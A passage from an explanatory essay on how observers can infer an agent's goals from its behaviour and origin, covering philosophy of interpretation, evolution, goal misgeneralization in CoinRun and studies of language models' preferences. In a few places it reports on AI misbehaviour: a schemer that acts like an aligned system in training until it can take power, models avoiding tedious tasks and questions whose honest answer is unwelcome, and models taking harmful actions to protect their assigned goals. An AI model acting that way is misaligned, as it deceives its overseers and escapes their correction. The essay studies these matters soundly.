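The authors assume a reasonable programming language, in which short programs can carry out steps like these, and admit that the result is false in some rigged languages.

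The argument shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but not that they are shorter than the sensible explanation. If the sensible explanation were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour the sensible explanation by about a million to one. The authors believe the sensible explanation is much longer, but they present this only as a conjecture.

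Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to describe every bias exactly. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include how strong the effect is in each case and which choices count as mistakes. People's judgments about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. This argument is fairly convincing for humans, but less so for an agent with few biases.

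The reversed explanation in the last row is harder to dismiss, because it is as detailed as the one in the first row and adds only two minus signs. A program that finds the lowest number needn't even be longer than one that finds the highest. So simplicity gives us almost no reason to think Howard wants a long life rather than an early death.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals or planning that nobody can derive from observation alone. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since whether Howard wants a long life seems to be a fact about Howard, not about what he ought to do. But observers need some standard to decide which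 of his choices are mistakes.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer where simulated agents are heading, and explicitly assumes that each agent follows a nearly shortest path to its goal. It acknowledges that strongly irrational behaviour would "sever the link between intention and behavior".

### Kosoy's proposal

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks behaviour can reveal more than Armstrong's work suggests. Her idea is that an agent probably has a certain goal if it achieves that goal much better than most policies would. One of her proposals makes the probability of a utility function U proportional to:

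2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵁ⁾ / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

K(U) is the description length of U. The random policy comes from a distribution that favours short programs. A goal therefore gets more weight if it is simple and if the agent is unusually good at achieving it.

Take a strong chess program that is 10,000 bits long. Suppose the goal of winning at chess takes 500 bits to describe, and a random policy has only a 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ chance of playing at least as well. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula treats the different explanations:

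- *It wants to win.* The weight is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁷⁵⁰⁰.
- *It wants to lose.* Nearly every policy loses at least as often as a strong program does, so the weight is only about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.
- *It wants nothing.* Every policy does equally well, so the weight is less than 1.
- *It wants to make exactly the moves it makes.* This goal takes about 10,000 bits to describe, because it contains the whole program. A random policy has a chance of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of being that program, so the weight is at most about 1.

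Winning is by far the most probable goal, and the degenerate explanations have almost no weight. But the formula's result depends on how one draws the random policies. If coin tosses determined each move, a random policy would almost never reproduce a long series of games, so the goal of making exactly those moves would eventually become the most probable.

The proposal works best for agents that do something difficult. A policy of always taking pears is about as short to describe as the goal of getting pears, so the formula gives almost no evidence that an agent with this policy wants pears. Kosoy had earlier proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that makes this explicit. An agent scores highly only if every policy that does as well is much more complicated than the agent's goal and beliefs put together.

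Kosoy avoids the reversed explanation by assuming that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a fairly mild one. It could mislead us about an agent like Howard, who is better at avoiding needles than at staying alive. A critic objected that two different goals can have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the goal, not necessarily to identify it. She has also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, but thinks her formal statement of this is probably false and would need repair.

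### Measuring goal-directedness

A less ambitious question is how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal that we have already specified. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this by how well the goal predicts the behaviour. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. They find the value of β that makes a Boltzmann-rational cheese-seeker most like the mouse. They then compare its predictions with those of a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability that each gives to what the mouse does:

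(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead. The sign would then show which way the mouse runs, but not whether it wants to avoid the cheese or wants the cheese and acts against that goal.

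One of their experiments shows how an inferred goal can be too narrow. An agent in a simulated grid had to reach a target area without going over a cliff. As they enlarged the target area in stages, the agent's score for its actual goal fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. They also had a program search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour. The score for that goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the target and so looked as if it wanted only those.

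The result also depends on what one measures. Any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it writes would be uninformative. They recommend looking at the effects of an agent's actions and leaving out the actions themselves.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. They conclude that the score measures only how well a particular model fits the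 mouse.

They are right that the observer has to choose the list of possible goals. But an experimenter can answer some of their questions by offering the mouse a different cheese or feeding it first. The mouse might always have some finer preference that nobody has tested, but the experiments would still rule out some goals on the list.

### The philosophers' answer

Philosophers met a similar problem in explaining how we work out what other people mean, believe and want. When a stranger says something that sounds absurd, we more often conclude that we have misunderstood her than that her beliefs are absurd. W. V. Quine recommended that translators do the same, and Donald Davidson argued that we couldn't understand anyone otherwise. Under his *principle of charity*, interpreters assume that a speaker is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of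 Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two assumptions coherence and correspondence.

Daniel Dennett applies a similar idea to anything whose behaviour we want to predict. He recommends treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. On his view, we are justified in saying a dog wants the sausages on the table if this helps us predict what it will do when we leave the room.

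David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) explains most precisely why interpreters need something like charity. It describes a person by two functions, one that gives each possible world a probability and one that gives it a value. The functions fit the person if, whatever evidence she gets, she does what has the highest expected value. Lewis proves that if one pair of functions fits, so do many perverse ones, because some possible worlds differ only in ways that affect neither what the person observes nor what she does, and swapping them changes no prediction.

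For example, suppose Nora gives money to a distant hospital and will never learn how the hospital used it. The natural interpretation is that she is 99% sure the money will heal people, which she values at 1, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will poison them, which she values at −1. A perverse interpretation swaps the two outcomes, so that she is 99% sure the money will poison people and values this at 1. In both cases, the expected value of giving is:

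0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle arises because an agent may plan badly, but Nora plans perfectly on both interpretations. Her behaviour fits a strange goal if she also has a strange belief. So even an observer who knows that an agent is perfectly rational can't always work out what it wants without also knowing what it believes.

Lewis's solution is to add principles of charity, which he also calls principles of "humanity". They favour interpretations on which a person has the attitudes we would think reasonable for someone who has lived her life. If she has grown up among liars, for instance, an interpreter should expect her to have some false beliefs. The principles also favour natural goals over gerrymandered ones. In one of Lewis's examples, the natural goal is a long life, and the gerrymandered goal is a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which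 case it is life for an even number of weeks.

A person can still have a gerrymandered goal, but we can attribute it to her only if her behaviour rules out the more natural interpretation. We could interpret Parfit's man as indifferent to agony on a Tuesday only if he chose it, or were disposed to. By the same standard, when Anscombe's woman says that she wants a saucer of mud for no purpose, we should look for a purpose before believing her.

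Lewis thinks that having a desire partly consists in being best interpreted as having it, so he doesn't regard charity as a guess about human psychology that might turn out to be false. If he is right, there is no hidden fact about Nora that could make the perverse interpretation true. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions would then be part of what it is to have a goal. But anyone who thinks Nora could secretly have the perverse attitudes while behaving exactly as she does will say that Lewis has only told us which interpretation to prefer.

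### Minds unlike ours

In practice, charity works like a prior that favours goals we find reasonable. This is a good prior for people, whose needs and upbringing we largely share, but it could be a poor one for other minds. If we met Bostrom's machine that only wants to count the sand on Boracay, charity would lead us to look for a further purpose, such as a geological survey. Almost any person who counted sand would have a further purpose, but the machine has none. We could eventually learn this by seeing it give up everything else for the count, but we might misinterpret it for a long time.

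Lewis thought that an interpreter needs to know what kind of creature he is interpreting. He tried in his original account to work out the beliefs and desires of an imaginary man, Karl, from the physical facts about him. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says that he had stated the problem too individualistically, in a way that would suit Karl only if Karl were unique. For an ordinary person, we can also consider what the same states of mind do in others of the same kind. An unfamiliar artificial mind may be the only one of its kind, apart from copies of itself.

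We have a good idea of what animals are likely to want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) lists feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses in most situations. If we know that a dog wants food, we can use its behaviour to work out where it thinks the food is. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many more combinations of the two could explain its behaviour. The paper suggests studying models that act as well as talk, because their actions might contradict what they say.

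Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew what the agent would do in every situation, but real observers see only some of an agent's behaviour. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, collects gold coins in training exactly as a system that wanted gold coins would. The two would behave differently if the schemer had a chance to take power, so Lewis could say that they have different goals. But someone who has seen only the training can't tell them apart, and charity would favour the more ordinary interpretation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well such an observer can predict what an agent will do in an environment where nobody has watched it. They assume that the agent's behaviour comes from a model of the world, and work out bounds on what it might do there.

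An observer could also look inside the agent to see how it reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her decision is the same either way, but if we could see that her brain had calculated the odds and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

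MacDermott and colleagues agree that looking inside an agent could distinguish goals that its behaviour doesn't, though they think the methods for doing this with neural networks are still at an early stage. We would also have to know what the parts inside the agent represent. If a number in Alice's head rises when Bob looks confident, it could be her estimate of his cards or a measure of how much she likes him. To tell which, we would have to see how the number affects the rest of her thinking and behaviour, which means interpreting her again.

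## How does an agent's origin make some goals more probable?

We often know how an agent came to exist, even if we have hardly watched it act and can't see inside it. We can then ask how probable a goal G is for an agent with origin O, written P(G | O), without having to compare every goal a mind could have.

Taking an agent's origin into account can give very different probabilities from a simplicity prior. Consider a rat that has just given birth and wants her pups fed, warm and in the nest. A program for this goal would have to define pups, warmth and nests, and might take 1,000 bits. A program for the goal of being as hot as possible might take 100. With these invented numbers, the simplicity prior makes the second goal about 2⁹⁰⁰, or 10²⁷¹, times as probable as the first. But once we know that the mind belongs to a mother rat, the first goal is very likely and the second very unlikely.

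This is not a contradiction, because the simplicity prior covers every mind a program could describe, and hardly any of them belong to rats. Learning that a mind belongs to a rat is therefore extremely informative.

We can estimate P(G | O) by looking at other agents with the same origin. A zoologist who discovers a new mammal can be confident that the mothers nurse their young, because this is true of thousands of known species. The description of the origin has to be specific enough, though. Fathers do much less for their young in most mammals, so we can better predict whether an animal will care for its young if we know it is a mother than if we know only that it is a mammal. If an agent is the first of its kind, we have to rely on understanding the process that made it.

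### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

Bostrom accepts that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal, but he suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. The first is *design competence*. If the designers can give an agent a stable goal of their choice, knowing who they are and what they want is enough to predict the agent's goal, even before they build it.

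The probability that the agent has goal G is then:

P(G) = P(success) × P(designers choose G) + P(failure) × P(G | failure)

If the designers are sure to succeed, the agent's goal depends only on which goal they choose. If they often fail, we also need to know which goals their failures tend to produce, and knowing their intentions may not help much in predicting that.

The second ground is *inheritance*. If someone made a digital copy of a human brain, the copy might keep the person's motives, even after improvements made it far more intelligent. Bostrom cautions that the copying or the improvements could damage those motives.

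His third ground is the instrumental convergence that Gallow tested with random desires. This convergence can help us predict what an agent will do, but not infer which terminal goal it has. Suppose 90% of agents that want to count sand would gather money, and so would 90% of agents that want to make paperclips. Seeing an agent gather money then doesn't change the relative probability of the two goals.

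Agents usually have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, but Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. An agent's origin is therefore a better guide to the goals it starts with than to the goals it will have much later.

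### What evolution makes probable

People easily apply what they know about human minds to minds with a different history. Bostrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have assumed that the alien would find her attractive. But men find women attractive because of how humans evolved, and the alien would have a different evolutionary history.

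Some other guesses about aliens are much safer, such as Bostrom's suggestion that they might care about food, injury and their young. He adds that a member of a social species might be loyal to its group and resent those who take benefits without contributing.

Animals that didn't avoid injury tended to die younger and leave fewer offspring, so fewer animals inherited their indifference to it. The same would be true of an animal that ignored the prospect of injury on one day in seven. Natural selection therefore makes an attitude like that of Parfit's man improbable, whether or not it is irrational.

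Care for relatives takes a little more explaining, because it can cost an animal some of its own offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour it when:

r × b > c

In this rule, c is the number of offspring the animal loses, b is the number its relatives gain, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Suppose an animal that calls out when it sees a hawk loses 0.1 offspring on average, because the call attracts attention, while its siblings nearby gain 0.3 between them. Since 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15 is more than 0.1, the tendency to call can spread. If the neighbours were cousins, the product would be only about 0.04, and the tendency would die out.

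The animal doesn't have to do this calculation or want its genes to spread. It only needs a motive that usually has the right effect. A reed warbler, for example, will feed a chick that begs in its nest, even if the chick is a cuckoo several times the warbler's size. Feeding its own young was the aim that mattered for selection, and feeding whatever is in the nest was a good enough *proxy*, a different aim that usually had the same result.

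Humans have proxies too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They suggest that proxies are often easier to learn because they are simpler or give more frequent feedback. An animal can tell at once whether a fruit is sweet, but would have to wait years to learn how eating it affected its number of grandchildren. The paper also cites work by Satinder Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better by the true standard when trained on a proxy.

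Selection also couldn't favour one kind of goal over the other while both led to the same behaviour. For most of human history, someone who wanted sex and loved her children would have had descendants whether or not she wanted descendants for their own sake. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and many people use it without feeling that they are defeating their own purposes.

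Natural selection makes an agent more likely to have goals that led to reproduction in the surroundings where its species evolved. It predicts broad kinds of goal better than their details. Even care for the young isn't universal, since many fish lay their eggs and leave.

### Several goals can fit the same training

Training an AI system is like selection in that it changes the system according to its results. In one early experiment, Langosco's team trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall.

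The network could therefore do equally well by going for the coin, going for the wall or just moving right. To find out what it had learned, the researchers put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They then let it pass through the end wall. The network reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so it wasn't aiming for the wall either.

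The network had two parts, one that chose moves and one that estimated how many points to expect. The second part's estimates were highest when the player was next to the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. So the same training gave the two parts different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

All three goals made success in training about equally probable, so by Bayes' rule their relative probabilities depended on which goal this kind of network was more likely to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which may partly explain which goals they learn, but simplicity doesn't obviously explain every result. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to see why finding something yellow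 should be a simpler goal than finding a diagonal line.

In a third game, each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned points. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. It seems to have learned to pursue something that had only been a means to points, much as Hubin's tap-turner came to want to turn on taps when she wasn't thirsty.

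These failures depended on the details of the training. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the network was much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment the following year and reported that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level was enough for the network to find coins elsewhere too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that learned to go for the coin without any information about rewards in the new levels, though it kept learning while playing them.

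The experiments don't show how often trained systems learn the wrong goal, since the researchers set up the games to make this possible. But the experiments show that "it was trained to collect coins" can be too vague a description of an agent's origin, because it leaves out where the coins were.

### How coherent are language models' preferences?

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. The model may acquire preferences even if nobody specifies which outcomes it should value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* by repeatedly asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".

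They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%.

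The larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, like the coffee drinker's preferences. Choosing at random between each pair would have produced cycles in 25% of sets. The team also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

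The models' preferences also became more similar as the models got larger. The researchers suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. If so, this is an example of a shared origin making the same preferences probable in different agents.

In one disturbing result, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked it to compare lives in the same countries on a five-point scale, and it chose the middle option, "No preference", for every pair. When they removed that option, it ranked some countries above others. They also found that trivial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

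This is a serious problem for reading a model's values directly from its answers, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from how choices changed with the number of lives. The model may also have learned to say "No preference" because people approve of that answer. And Mazeika and colleagues had tested their method by changing the language, punctuation and wording of their questions, and the rankings stayed very similar.

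They also have a plausible explanation for one effect of the order of options. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o said "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it always chose the money, and when they lowered the sum to $1,000, it always chose the car. GPT-4o seems to have said "A" both times to express indifference because it had no neutral option.

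### Newer tests

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test, based on the principle that someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

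Across 16 models and settings, this held for all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases on average, even though the models put the versions in the right order about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. But the test is strict, because each rate came from 20 answers, so a single different answer could lower it by five percentage points and make the whole series fail. The rates mostly rose with the quality of the statement, so the answers were far from random.

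A model's training seems to affect its score a great deal. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, while a version with further training scored 79.5%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since the first version had to be scored differently. Size mattered less than Mazeika's results suggested, and the medium-sized version of GPT-5.4 scored higher than the full-sized one. Letting the models reason before answering improved the scores of all three sizes.

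Other recent papers also find that models' preferences are only partly coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models make coherent economic choices but are also affected by features that should be irrelevant. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked each of its subjective questions five times with identical settings and got inconsistent answers to more than half of them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model switches between several rankings, which could explain these results. Each ranking could be coherent, but their average might look like a stable preference that the model doesn't have in any particular conversation.

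The best evidence for real preferences may come from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models had to do the tasks they chose. When offered a short or a long version of a task, the models chose the short one more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. This conflicts with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that greater capability doesn't bring more coherence, but the two teams measured coherence differently.

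Wang and colleagues also think training doesn't easily explain some of these preferences. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. So even people who know roughly how a model was made may fail to predict what it will choose.

### Terminal goals or regularities of choice?

Wang's team uses "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he sees. He has such a disposition, but it isn't obvious that he wants anything. A terminal goal should also lead the agent, given its beliefs, to take whatever means would help achieve the goal.

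Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for this. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, which predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write an entry for an imaginary competition, such as an essay or a grant proposal. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. One version named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and another named one it had ranked low.

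If the models had wanted the outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they preferred. But judges who didn't know which entry was which chose the one written for the preferred outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, since urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The sponsor's plans did have some effect, as the models wrote worse entries when the sponsor would fund something clearly harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor.

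The result is good evidence against treating these utility functions as descriptions of terminal goals, although the models may have known the competition was imaginary, or may have learned to work equally hard for any acceptable cause, as a conscientious lawyer might. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a preference will affect what a model does elsewhere. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) says that earlier work has found structured priorities in language models, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them.

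Another problem is that a fitted utility function gives every outcome a number without separating terminal goals from instrumental ones. One of Mazeika's outcomes was "You receive $500,000", and an agent that ranks this highly probably wants the money for what it can buy. Mazeika's team found that the larger models valued some situations according to what they were likely to lead to. We would expect this of an agent with instrumental goals, but it doesn't show what the agent ultimately wants.

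So the experiments show regular patterns in what the models choose, some of them quite stable, but very little about terminal goals. They don't rule out such goals in language models, because a terminal goal could be missing from the list of outcomes or have little effect on the quality of an essay. Better experiments of the same kind might not settle the question, since behaviour alone can't always identify an agent's goal.

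### Minds of unknown origin

If we don't know where a mind came from, we have to consider each possible origin in proportion to its probability:

P(G) = P(O₁) × P(G | O₁) + P(O₂) × P(G | O₂) + …

Suppose we receive a message from another planet and want to know whether the sender cares about avoiding injury for its own sake. We might guess that the probability is 0.9 if the sender evolved and 0.1 if it is a machine. If there is a 60% chance that it evolved, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If there is only a 10% chance that it evolved, the overall probability falls to 0.18. Changing our estimate of the sender's origin changes the probability of this goal more than threefold, even though our beliefs about evolved minds and machines stay the same.

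For a machine, we would also need to know who built it and how good they were at giving machines the goals they chose. If its designers evolved, we can infer something about what they wanted from how selection shaped them. If we can't describe an agent's origin at all, P(G | O) is no easier to estimate than our original prior over all possible goals.

Our knowledge of evolution probably applies to more minds than our knowledge of language models. Any creature that inherits its traits from parents and can die of its injuries is under some evolutionary pressure to avoid injury, whatever it is made of. The preferences measured in language models may come largely from human writing and from what human developers reward. They are a reasonable guide to the preferences of similarly trained models, but a model trained on the writing of another species might have very different ones.
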